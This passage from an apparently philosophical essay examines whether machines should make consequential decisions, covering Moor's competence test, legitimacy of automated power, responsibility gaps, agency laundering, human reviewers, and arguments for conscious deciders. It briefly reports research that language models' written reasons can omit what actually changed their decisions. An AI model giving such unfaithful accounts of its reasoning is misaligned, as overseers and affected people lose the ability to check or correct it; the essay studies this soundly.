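Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether lawmakers should let a computer settle a case or insist on a human. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but he thought people should not give them such tasks, because a computer would always decide on grounds that no human being ought to accept. However intelligent it became, he wrote, it would remain alien to human concerns.

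In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor replied that nobody can know in advance how well computers will decide, so people have to test them on one kind of decision at a time.

### Moor's case for testing

Moor thinks the right test depends on how clear the standards are. Betting on horses has clear standards, so a record of winners is enough, and it hardly matters if the bettor cannot explain her choices. But nobody can simply count a professor's correct grades, because the standards for grading are fuzzy, so we have to look at the reasons the professor gives.

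His example of a computer that gave reasons was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and it could show a doctor which rules had led to its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

Judges and psychiatrists also work with fuzzy standards. Moor asks what we should say if a computer supported its verdicts with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Weizenbaum insists its grounds would still be unacceptable, but Moor finds no argument for this beyond the claim that computers are outsiders. But an informed outsider can be competent. A visiting doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer that never catches an infection may be very good at treating infections.

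Moor's reply is convincing about ability, but his test has become harder to apply. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules it had used, but a language model's written reasons can leave out whatever changed its decision, as Arcuschin and colleagues found in admissions decisions. An excellent justification is therefore weaker evidence of competence than Moor assumed.

He does not conclude that a competent computer may decide anything. He considers three general limits and rejects each of them:

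- Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. But if a computer's diagnoses saved many lives, doctors' enjoyment of diagnosis would be a poor reason to stop it.
- Computers should never make decisions that humans make better. But some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a few more mistakes.
- Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. But if computers drove safely and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, it might be better to keep the passengers from doing so.

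The one limit Moor accepts is that computers should never choose our basic goals and values, such as human happiness and the relief of suffering, or decide which matter most. People judge every other decision by those goals and have no further standard for checking a change in the goals themselves. Moor thinks this limit rules out very little, since humans rarely revise such goals either.

### Values inside the computation

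People constantly rank their goals against each other, often without noticing. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, explain how this happens when an institution chooses what its software should predict. An admissions office may want students who will do well, need the place and contribute to campus life. If it trains a model to predict grades, it puts the first goal above the others, perhaps only because grades were the easiest to measure.

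They discuss a health system that used software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Its developers had trained the software to predict each patient's costs. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they received less care, so the software underestimated their needs. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still made this mistake. A test of competence would have caught the mistake only if the testers had first asked what the software was supposed to be good at.

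Barocas and colleagues add that the health system may have wanted to cut costs. In that case, the developers chose the right target for their client, and the objection is to the client's goal. Values can also enter when programmers turn a written policy into code. If the policy is vague, they have to fill the gaps themselves, which means they make policy without the authority to do so.

Moor could answer that people, not the computer, made all these choices. He could also say that software forces people to be explicit about them. Barocas and colleagues cite research on American housing authorities that gave veterans priority over households struggling with very high rents. The authorities may have intended this, but they seldom explained why in their deliberations. If they had needed to pick a target for a model to predict, they would have had to say whom the policy was meant to help.

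So Moor's limit still holds despite the objection, but it is much harder to respect than he suggests. A university would have to make sure that the people responsible for its goals also chose the target, and that they knew they were making a choice about values. Even then, a language model's sympathies could affect its estimates, as happened with some models in the giraffe experiment, and so introduce values that nobody chose.

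### Accuracy and entitlement

Even if the university's software passes every test and the university has chosen its target well, it does not yet follow that anyone may use the software to refuse scholarships. Moor himself separates the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only the president has the power to do so.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that much of the writing on automated decisions overlooks this difference. In their example, a brilliant investor has a friend who wastes money. She would manage his finances better than he does, and she has his interests at heart, but she is not entitled to manage them. If he signed a document giving her control, she would become entitled to, even though her skill had not changed.

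They follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in asking who holds power, how the holder uses it, and what for. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how power is used, while legitimacy concerns who holds it. They point out that public trust doesn't establish legitimacy either, since people thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until the scandals broke.

Some philosophers disagree because they think power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. This is plausible in an emergency, when a bystander who knows first aid may start giving orders. Stone and Mittelstadt can allow for such cases, because they accept that good ends sometimes justify using a power that nobody had a right to. Their example is the apartheid government in South Africa enforcing the law against murder. But awarding scholarships is not an emergency, so the university needs a better defence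 than its success rate.

Barocas and colleagues agree that legitimacy comes first. They say that making facial analysis equally accurate for every racial group does not address the objection that it is used for oppression. But they also make accuracy part of legitimacy. Their hardest example is software that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. They report that a typical deployed model has an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model scoring 0.75 would put one in four such pairs in the wrong order, and some families would lose their children as a result. They ask how accurate a model must be before an agency may use it at all, and admit there is no easy answer.

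Stone and Mittelstadt criticise them for confusing how power is used with who is entitled to it. I think the two positions are compatible. An agency that removed children at random would be abusing its power even if parliament had created the agency to protect children. Poor accuracy can therefore end an agency's entitlement to power, though good accuracy cannot create one.

### Borrowed authority

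The university can reply that it was always entitled to refuse scholarships and now uses software to do so. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this kind of reply. A company that may lawfully hire and fire does not need separate permission for each new method, and many lenders and insurers that use automated systems may already be acting legitimately.

They think a new justification is necessary when automation changes who holds the power or what the power is. The American company Northpointe sold courts a program called COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. This gave the company influence over who stayed in jail before trial, a power that had belonged to the state. Judges' power also changed, because they could rely on scores without being able to see how they were calculated.

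Consent could give the system this authority, but only if it is informed and voluntary. The scholarship applicant may not know that the software exists, and if every university uses something similar, she cannot avoid it by applying elsewhere. The system might also be justified by reasons that no reasonable person could reject, but Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that such reasons are sufficient. Reasonable people disagree, for instance, about how many harmless defendants a court may detain to avoid releasing one who is dangerous.

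Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about authorisation by democratic institutions. Parliaments already do this for insurers by setting capital requirements and banning discrimination, while leaving individual premiums to the companies. They could likewise set limits for automated decisions and let experts handle the technical details. Citizens in real democracies have very unequal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that such legitimacy comes in degrees.

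Taken together, these arguments suggest that the university may use its software to refuse scholarships if it meets four conditions:

- The university has the power to refuse scholarships, and no law or rule of its own requires a person to do it.
- People with authority over scholarships choose the target and the cutoff, instead of leaving them to the company that sold the software.
- The software does only the job they approved, so nobody starts using its scores to expel students.
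- The university can defend the target, show that the predictions hold up for its own applicants, and give the applicant a way to correct mistakes or add facts.

Barocas and colleagues recount a case that shows why the last condition matters. An assessor was filling in a form that determined how much home care a state would provide, and entered "none" under foot problems because the person was an amputee. Anyone with the power to look beyond the form could have corrected this.

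None of the four conditions requires the software to be conscious, but they do require somebody to choose, defend and correct. Critics of automation often argue that only a conscious being can answer for a decision in this way.

### Whether responsibility requires consciousness

In the year Moor's article appeared, an IBM presentation included a warning that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze quotes it in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Goetze points out that even the most accurate system makes some mistakes, and that a correct output can still do harm, so someone must still answer for an accurate system's decisions.

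Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, explain what answering involves with an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain is morally responsible because the ship's safety was his job, his actions help explain the wreck, and he had the capacity to understand and control what he was doing. Passengers can therefore demand his reasons and resent him if those reasons are bad. If an autopilot brings the ship home through a storm, passengers may be impressed or relieved, but it would make little sense for them to respect the autopilot.

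An argument that links this capacity to consciousness goes as follows:

1. To be responsible for a decision about someone, a being must understand the moral reasons for and against it.
2. Only a being with experiences can understand moral reasons.
3. So a non-conscious system cannot be responsible for such a decision.

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, connects moral agency with accountability. He argues that dogs act but only people can deliberate on reasons, and that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, compares algorithms to zombies. She argues that someone who doesn't know what pain is like can't understand what it means to inflict it, and that algorithms are therefore neither autonomous nor accountable.

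Semler (2025) rejects the second premise. According to the summary of her paper in MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, she argues that a being could act, have moral concepts and moral understanding, and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. Véliz's claim is most persuasive about pain, but it is less clear why a system would need experience to understand that an institution should not break a promise. The claim also cannot mean that a person must have felt the particular harm, since we blame a man who fires an employee for being pregnant.

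But responsibility may involve more than understanding. We punish people partly so that they suffer for what they did, or at least feel its seriousness, and a non-conscious system could do neither. This is a good reason to think that punishing such a system would be pointless, but a weaker reason to deny that it could be answerable in other ways. Courts, for example, fine companies and order them to explain themselves. Defenders of the consciousness requirement can fairly reply that the directors who read the order and the shareholders who feel the loss are conscious.

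By contrast, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They distinguish being the source of a wrong, which a program can be, from being responsible for it, and they do not claim that such an agent deserves blame. They suggest that people deal with a harmful program by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

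On their view, the software can have wronged the applicant even if no programmer was careless. But deleting the software would not get her an explanation or the money. For either, she needs somebody to take up her complaint, and some philosophers have argued that with learning machines there may be no such person.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 and called it the responsibility gap. Older machines follow rules that people set in advance, but a learning machine can change its rules while it operates. Matthias argued that, as a result, sometimes nobody has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it does. One of his examples is a toy that learns its way around a new home and injures a child.

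Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined one that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. He argued that the more independently the weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it out. He also argued that no one can punish the weapon, because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

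Goetze traces the gap to two common conditions for responsibility. A person must have controlled what she did and been in a position to know what she was doing. Nobody seems to meet the first condition if software decides without anyone's approval, or the second if nobody can predict its outputs. Large organisations make the problem worse because dozens of people may each have contributed a little.

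The best reply is that the argument is about the wrong action. Nobody at the toy company controlled how the toy moved on the day it hurt the child, but someone decided to sell a heavy, unpredictable machine for use around toddlers. Rubel and colleagues point out that the company can be responsible for that decision, particularly if it skipped the tests. They leave open whether any real gaps exist, but warn that a company could claim one as an excuse by saying that the machine's learning was too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the accident.

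Unlike this reply, Goetze's proposal covers a company that tested the toy thoroughly and was unlucky. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, we may not blame the parents, but we expect them to apologise, explain and pay. Goetze thinks developers and users have a similar duty to take responsibility for their systems, because the systems come out of their professional roles. This means explaining the outputs, correcting mistakes, and replacing any system they cannot explain. The comparison is not perfect, since parents love their children and companies can dissolve themselves. Goetze accepts that laws are needed too, and mentions Helen Nissenbaum's proposal to make developers pay for the harm their software causes even if they did nothing wrong.

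### A person who checks the output

Institutions more often respond by having an employee approve each output before it takes effect. If the university asks its registrar to do this, she has some control over each refusal and a chance to learn what it is based on, so there should be no gap. But if she has to approve 300 refusals in three hours, she has 36 seconds for each.

Experiments give reason to doubt that such reviewers catch most errors. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

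Reviewers sometimes do better outside the laboratory. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow their screening software's recommendation when a technical fault had caused it to display the wrong risk score. These workers had the caller's account of the family, but the laboratory reviewers also had evidence of their own, the image, so access to evidence does not guarantee that a reviewer will use it well.

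Catching errors is also only half of the task, because a reviewer can overrule the software when it is right. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that she mistakenly changes. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Her review reduces errors only if

ec > (1 − e)w

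Suppose the software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants. The registrar corrects 30 of those mistakes but also reverses 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which is 45. The university ends up with 70 + 45 = 115 wrong decisions instead of 100. Under Moor's approach, the university would have a good reason to stop her from overriding the software. The more accurate the software is, the more careful she has to be, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct outputs she could wrongly reverse.

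Even a careful reviewer may have too little information to judge a system's output. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines someone who must decide whether to adopt an animal she cannot see. Software tells her how likely it is to be a dog, and its makers advertise a high success rate. But the software learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs, so it might mistake a wolf on a lawn for a dog. Babushkina argues that a responsible person must ask whether the output gives her a good reason to act. Neither the person adopting the animal nor the registrar who sees only "0.58" can answer that question.

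Rubel and colleagues discuss two writers who think such arrangements can also be unfair to the reviewer. Ben Wagner describes people who are responsible for a system but have little real power over it, because they lack time or training or have stopped paying attention. Madeleine Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the rest of the car. If the registrar's name is on the letter, the applicant will blame her and may never ask who gave her only 36 seconds for the review.

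### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues have a name for what the university would be doing if it used its software, or its registrar, to avoid such questions. They call it "agency laundering", by analogy with criminals who hide illegal cash by mixing it with the takings of an honest business. Someone launders her agency if she meets five conditions:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
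2. She gives another person, thing or process a part in causing what happens there.
3. She suggests that it has qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This hides how much she herself caused.
5. As a result, she does not properly account for things she is responsible for.

In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears a row, so he appoints a committee of people he knows will vote to abolish it. When colleagues complain, he says it was the committee's decision. If he had set up the committee because he believed in democratic government, and merely expected it to agree with him, he would not have laundered anything. He would owe his colleagues an explanation for appointing it, and could give an honest one.

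Moor noticed the same danger in 1979. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% cut in staff, when the computer had only listed the 20% of employees who had joined most recently.

The definition also separates cases that look alike. Uber sent drivers messages to keep them working. Some reminded a driver that she was close to her own earnings goal, and Rubel and colleagues do not count these as laundering, because Uber's part in them was plain. Other messages predicted that fares would soon rise in some area. Drivers hurried there, and the extra supply could stop fares from rising. Rubel and colleagues count these messages as laundering, because Uber's chief executive had said that the market set the price, although Uber had designed the pricing system and sent the messages. They also accuse a Houston school district of laundering for using software to identify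 teachers for dismissal.

They clear the courts of wrongdoing in the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge looked at his COMPAS scores before sentencing him in the maximum range. *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020) reports that the program's maker had warned against using it for sentencing. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had also given independent reasons. It ruled that courts may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

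That rule keeps a judge from blaming his decision on the score. But it does not prove that his independent reasons led to the decision, and Rubel and colleagues admit that he might have found them afterwards. People can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. A court could reduce the risk by having the judge write down a provisional sentence before he sees the score. Similarly, the university could give the registrar a sample of files without their scores and compare her decisions with the software's.

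### Who has to be conscious

Suppose the university does all this properly. A committee sets the cutoff, the software sends the letters, and no one reads the applicant's file beforehand. When she complains, the registrar opens her file, explains why the university requires 0.60, learns that the failed exam fell during a hospital stay, and gives her the scholarship. She has had a real answer from someone who could change the result, although the registrar did not make the original decision.

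People in institutions already answer for decisions that other people made. A head teacher who was on leave when a colleague marked a student's work still answers for the mark, and she can have the work marked again. So even if only conscious beings can be responsible, it does not follow that the decider must be conscious. That would follow only if no one but the decider could answer for a decision, and ordinary practice contradicts this.

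Having someone answer for a decision afterwards is not enough when the harm cannot be undone. A student wrongly refused money can be paid later, but a prisoner wrongly held for a year cannot get that year back, so the case for having someone check the decision before it takes effect is stronger for the prisoner. That case depends on the checker being good at finding mistakes, because a conscious person who approves everything she sees does not protect him.

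If the university uses a language-model agent, the registrar may also be unable to discover why it refused the applicant, and repeating its written reasons could mislead both of them. She can explain why the university uses the agent, but to give reasons for this refusal she would have to read the file and decide the case again herself. With a system that opaque, the answerable human has to act as the decider for applicants who appeal.

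## Whether people are owed a decider that can understand their situation

Suppose a cancer patient asks her insurer to pay for a drug that might give her another year, and the insurer's software rejects the request. Specialists who later review her file agree with the decision, because the drug has hardly ever worked on tumours like hers. A manager is responsible for the software, can be asked to explain the decision, and would correct a mistake. Some philosophers and lawyers think she has still been wronged, because nobody who understands what it is to be dying considered her request before the software rejected it.

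Arguments that people are owed a decider that can understand their situation appeal to respect, the proper consideration of reasons, and equality between citizens. Only some of these arguments require the decider to be conscious.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues from "recognition respect", a term the philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced in 1977. It is the respect people deserve simply for being moral agents, whatever they have achieved or done. A murderer has as much claim to it as the judge who sentences him. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

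1. Everyone deserves recognition respect.
2. When a decision goes to the core of someone's life, this respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. That person must grasp what the decision means for this particular life, endorse it as her own judgement, and communicate it.
3. AI systems cannot do this.
4. So leaving such a decision to an AI system fails to respect the person it affects, even if the decision is right.

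Few people would dispute that everyone deserves respect, but the claim about moral weight is more controversial. Susienka thinks that a doctor or judge already has duties to the particular person in front of them. She is not asking who should take the blame for a mistake, because her cases may not involve one. If a judge merely reads out a sentence that software has chosen, the judge reports a conclusion without making it their own.

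It is unclear how much the judge has to feel. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person should not leave us unmoved. But a judge might read every page of a man's file, listen to him, answer each of his lawyer's arguments, send him to prison for life and still sleep well. It would be odd to say that she wronged him by not being more upset. If bearing the weight means giving a case the attention it deserves and standing by the decision, a judge can do it with little emotion, and it is less obvious that a non-conscious system never could. If it means being moved by what is at stake, the decider needs phenomenal consciousness.

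Susienka's reasons for excluding machines also go beyond consciousness. She says machines lack self-consciousness, emotions, bodies like ours and the vulnerability that people share. A conscious machine that could never fall ill would still lack that vulnerability. She adds that even a machine able to bear the weight of deciding would not have the obligations that people have to one another. So proof that an AI judge had experiences would probably not be enough for her to accept it.

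She also objects that software judges people by statistics about others like them, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This is too strong, because if a drug helped only 3 of the last 400 patients with a certain tumour, there is good reason to expect it not to help the next one, and a caring doctor would rely on the same figure. Her objection is stronger when the software ignores something that sets this patient apart from the others.

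Another argument is that handing decisions to software may harm the people who hand them over. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence may begin to doubt the law that requires it. If software applies the law, fewer people have occasion to doubt it, and Susienka fears that citizens will stop feeling responsible for how their society treats its members. This could be a serious loss even if no single defendant had a complaint. It is a reason to keep people involved in enough cases to notice bad laws, though perhaps not in every case.

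Susienka thinks people have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones. She does not propose a complete ban. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that someone from a group that courts have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. If that person may choose an AI judge, the right to a human decision is like the right to a lawyer, which a defendant can give up, and using one would wrong only those who had not agreed to it.

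### Considering the right reasons

A judge who tosses a coin to decide whether a defendant gets bail wrongs him, even if she openly admits it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) use this example in *What we owe to decision-subjects* to introduce a duty of "due consideration", which requires deciders to use a procedure that responds properly to people's moral claims on how the decision is made. The coin that settled the tied scholarship did not breach this duty because the committee had already weighed the applicants' merits, whereas the judge ignores reasons that could still settle the matter.

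Some duties of consideration apply to how deciders establish facts. Grant and colleagues imagine a defendant whose long criminal record gives him a high score on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. The program cannot take this into account. A judge who followed the score would treat him unfairly, even if the program were more accurate than judges on average. Deciders must also ignore some evidence. An employer should not reject people because of their race, even if past discrimination has made race a predictor of performance at work.

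A decider has other duties when choosing what to do once the facts are known. If an employer has promised a job to one of her staff, she must give that promise weight when she fills the post. Software that finds the most productive candidate might leave the promise out.

An opaque system can breach any of these duties without anyone noticing. One tool for screening job applications treated the name Jared as a sign that an applicant would do well, presumably because the company that supplied its data once had a star employee named Jared. Grant and colleagues conclude that institutions often have a strong reason to avoid systems whose rules nobody can inspect, although other reasons may outweigh it.

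None of this requires the decider to be conscious. As Grant and colleagues point out, these duties constrain the rules a procedure follows and leave open what kind of thing follows them. A zombie or a program could follow the right rules. People are also opaque, since they often misreport their reasons and let race or sex influence their decisions. Grant and colleagues accept that this is a reason to distrust human deciders too. They suggest that simple models with readable rules will often be the best choice, because they often predict better than experts and about as well as opaque systems. So this part of their argument can favour a machine over a person.

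Grant and colleagues think many decisions also require "agential consideration", which means that a full moral agent must reason in good faith about the person's claims. Their examples include choosing treatment for an unconscious partner, representing constituents and managing a client's investments. In their main thought experiment, a court summons jurors as usual, then sends them home and uses software models of them to assess the evidence instead. Each model applies the rules its juror would have applied and reaches the verdict she would have reached. Grant and colleagues find this objectionable even though nothing is wrong with the rules or the result. They think a full moral agent should decide whether to punish someone and take responsibility for the punishment on behalf of the community, which the models cannot do.

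The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly for other reasons. People may not believe that the models are perfect, even though that is part of the story. Defendants in some countries also have a legal right to a jury of their peers, and Grant and colleagues agree that this explains part of the problem. Someone who thinks, as Semler does, that a non-conscious being could understand and respond to moral reasons could add that a perfect model of a careful juror might itself be a moral agent.

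Grant and colleagues find it plausible that criminal defendants should have their case considered by fellow citizens, and that neither foreigners nor sentient machines would be an adequate substitute. Foreigners are conscious, so they must be excluded for some other reason, such as not belonging to the community in whose name the court punishes. Anyone who argues that deciders must be conscious would still have to show that only conscious beings can belong to that community.

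### Judges who could be judged

A juror who convicts a man of dangerous driving could be in the dock herself next year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, think this possibility is part of what makes her verdict an act of self-government. They call the ideal "role-reversibility". Their argument has these steps:

1. In a democracy, people judge one another as equals.
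2. They do so only if those who decide could also be on the receiving end of such decisions.
3. A machine could not be on the receiving end of a criminal trial.
4. So a machine should not replace a juror or judge, however accurate it is.

They accept that machines may one day outperform people, so their argument does not depend on human skill at catching errors. They add, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

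Role-reversibility requires that the decider could also be subject to such a decision, but what that takes is debatable. A court could order the police to lock a computer in a cell, but the computer would presumably lose nothing by being there. Prison is a punishment because it matters to the prisoner. If things can matter only to beings with experiences, role-reversibility requires phenomenal consciousness. But consciousness is not enough, because a conscious machine that did not mind confinement would not share the defendant's risk either.

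The requirement that the roles could be reversed is hard to apply strictly, even to people. A citizen who decides immigration cases usually cannot be deported from her own country, and a sixty-year-old judge will never stand trial as a child. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask only for a "meaningful sense" in which the roles could be reversed. The immigration judge might meet that standard because she could have been born elsewhere. But then her ability to imagine the other person's position seems to matter more than any real risk to herself.

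Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, and that it could be essential to achieving them with human judges but unnecessary with AI judges. For example, people above the law may be tempted to make it harsh for everyone else. Subjecting human judges to the law reduces that temptation, but software that gains nothing from other people's punishment may not have it.

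Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) defend the ideal again in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, arguing that it makes mercy easier and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. A program could shorten sentences in cases like those where judges have been merciful. Whether that would be mercy depends on whether mercy requires a certain motive, such as seeing oneself in the defendant. A prisoner released five years early may not care about the motive. But if a rule always grants him the reduction, he is entitled to it, and people are not usually entitled to mercy.

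Ebrahimi Afrouzi's 2024 article *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* describes a creature that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. If it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, the creature can explain only which words tend to follow which. That gives Tom no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks all AI judges that rely on correlations would have this defect, because they lack a rationale that even tries to justify the ruling. He says his argument would still hold if they were conscious.

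One might object that a human judge's reasoning also comes from processes in neurons that have nothing to do with justice. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that human reasoning exists at a higher level than neurons, whereas a program's higher level is the statistical process itself. The second claim is doubtful, because a language model trained on statistical patterns might still compare reasons, as a brain does using electrical signals. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, and the evidence on models' written reasons is too mixed to justify much confidence either way.

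### What human deciders really offer

These arguments are all more convincing when the human decider is attentive and fair. The cancer patient might instead get a reviewer who rejects fifty requests in a morning and spends less than a minute on hers. He is conscious, but he doesn't consider what the refusal means for her. Ebrahimi Afrouzi mentions evidence that judges give harsher sentences when they haven't had lunch, although other researchers have questioned whether hunger explains the pattern. A judge who despises a defendant may look him in the eye and still treat him with less respect than a program that applies the same procedure to everyone.

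Susienka could answer that we can demand better of a careless official because he can do what respect requires. But this does not help the patient if the insurer knows that its reviewers, like the registrar with 36 seconds for each refusal, never have time to give her the attention that Susienka's argument requires.

People could also show concern for the patient earlier, when they write the rule for the decision. Suppose doctors and former patients spend months deciding which drugs the insurer should fund. They listen to people who are dying, and to others whose treatment would have to wait if the money ran out. They then write a rule, and software applies it. The rule's writers understand what is at stake, and since they do not know whose requests will come later, they cannot favour anyone.

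But the people who wrote the rule could not think of everything. Perhaps the rule depends on whether a drug gives patients a reasonable chance of another year, and this patient wants only six more weeks, so that she can meet her first grandchild. Grant and colleagues think institutions often cannot anticipate all the claims people will have. Concern at the policy stage therefore seems enough when a case raises nothing new, but otherwise somebody or something has to recognise that the rule was not written with this person in mind.

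### Four decisions

Most decisions require little understanding from the decider, and a £60 parking fine is an example. The fine rarely affects anything central to a driver's life, and she has no personal relationship with the council. She should still be able to explain that she stopped because her passenger was having a heart attack. If a program could take in that explanation and cancel the fine, it is hard to see what she would lose. A small fine can still be serious for someone on a low income, for whom £60 may be a week's food, but an appeal that considers hardship would address this.

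A refused scholarship matters more, but it does not clearly belong among the decisions Susienka expects to need protection, which concern liberty, health and relationships. The applicant's strongest claim is that the university should consider her hospital stay before it treats her failed exam as a sign of weakness. A careful non-conscious system might do that as well as a tutor. If she wants more, such as a decider who knows what the award would mean to her, she would have to appeal to respect or agential consideration.

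In the case of the denied treatment, it helps to separate the refusal from how the patient learns of it. Her own doctor can check the software's grounds for refusing, tell her in person and talk with her about the time she has left. This would give her much of what she lacked when the software sent a letter. Susienka requires the person who breaks the news to stand behind the decision as well, so the doctor must be free to challenge it. If the doctor has examined the decision and agrees with it, it is less clear that she must also have made it.

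The case for requiring a conscious decider is strongest for life sentences. A court that imposes one not only keeps a dangerous man away from other people but also condemns him on behalf of the community. It is hard to see how the community has condemned him if none of its members considered what he did. A judge could meet this requirement while using software to check her reasoning, but not if she just signed whatever the software produced.

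Even for life sentences, accuracy could outweigh respect. Suppose that of every 1,000 life sentences judges impose, ten go to people who do not deserve them, and that software would reduce this to two. Insisting on judges would then mean eight more people serving life sentences they do not deserve. Susienka allows for such trade-offs, as do Grant and colleagues. A court might avoid this one by requiring the judge and the software to agree before anyone gets a life sentence. The software could then block a life sentence that the judge would have imposed, but could not impose one by itself.

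### What people say they want

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) tested whether the public objects to machine deciders. They first surveyed 242 people in the United States and Canada online. One group read that a human driver would make life-and-death decisions in a new car model, and the other read that a computer program would. Both groups then rated three statements from 1 to 5, including one about whether it was appropriate for the driver or program to make these decisions. Higher scores meant greater acceptance.

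The average was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program, a large difference of 1.6 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who read about the driver would give a higher rating than a random person who read about the program about 87% of the time. But 2.80 is just below the middle of the scale, so people were on average closer to neutral about the program than firmly against it. The gap comes more from their strong approval of human drivers.

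Further studies covered parole, medicine and the military. People still preferred human deciders when Bigman and Gray told them the outcome was good, so expecting bad results cannot fully explain the aversion to machine deciders.

Bigman and Gray link the aversion to how people perceive minds. Psychologists distinguish perceived agency, the capacity to think and plan, from perceived experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes earlier research in which people attributed moderate agency but little experience to machines. In Bigman and Gray's data, the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel statistically accounted for part of the aversion. People may object because machines lack minds, but those who already dislike machine deciders might also be readier to say that machines lack minds.

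In a more direct test, Bigman and Gray tried to make a machine seem more capable of experience, but people did not become more willing to let it decide. The attempt may have been too weak to change their minds about the machine, or feeling may matter less to them than the earlier results suggest. Presenting the machine as more expert did make people more willing, but only when its advantage was especially obvious. Restricting it to giving advice also helped.

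Other findings are mixed. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research in which people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* discusses work by Laakasuo, which suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey to protect a patient's autonomy. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She suspects that people's mistrust of one another and of politicians may partly explain this support.

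Bigman and Gray's participants judged imaginary cases, four years before ChatGPT made talking with a machine ordinary for many people. They were not awaiting parole or treatment themselves, and someone whose requests had repeatedly gone to a hostile official might answer differently.

Even a perfect survey would show only whether people accept machine deciders. A hundred years ago, a survey might have found a strong aversion to women as judges. A government could have used that result to anticipate resistance, but it would not have shown that women had no right to judge. Similarly, public support for AI legislators in a poll does not entitle a program to a seat in parliament. A parliament could authorise such a system, as Stone and Mittelstadt suggest, but survey respondents only report how they feel.

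Attitudes may bear on respect more directly, because whether a gesture insults someone depends partly on what people take it to mean. If most patients feel that a machine's refusal treats them as worthless, an insurer has a reason not to send one. That reason would weaken if people got used to such letters, but Susienka's objection would still apply. She fears that the practice would change how people see themselves and one another, and getting used to it could be part of the harm.

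## Machines that grade, admit and sort students

Educational decisions differ in how much they matter and how easily someone can undo them. A maths app that gives a nine-year-old another subtraction problem when she is ready for multiplication wastes two minutes, and her answer may help correct the app's estimate of her ability. A teacher who marks a history essay too low can mark it again, but by then the student may have concluded that she is bad at history. If a student loses a place at medical school because of a wrong A-level grade, the school may have filled its places by the time she receives a corrected certificate in November.

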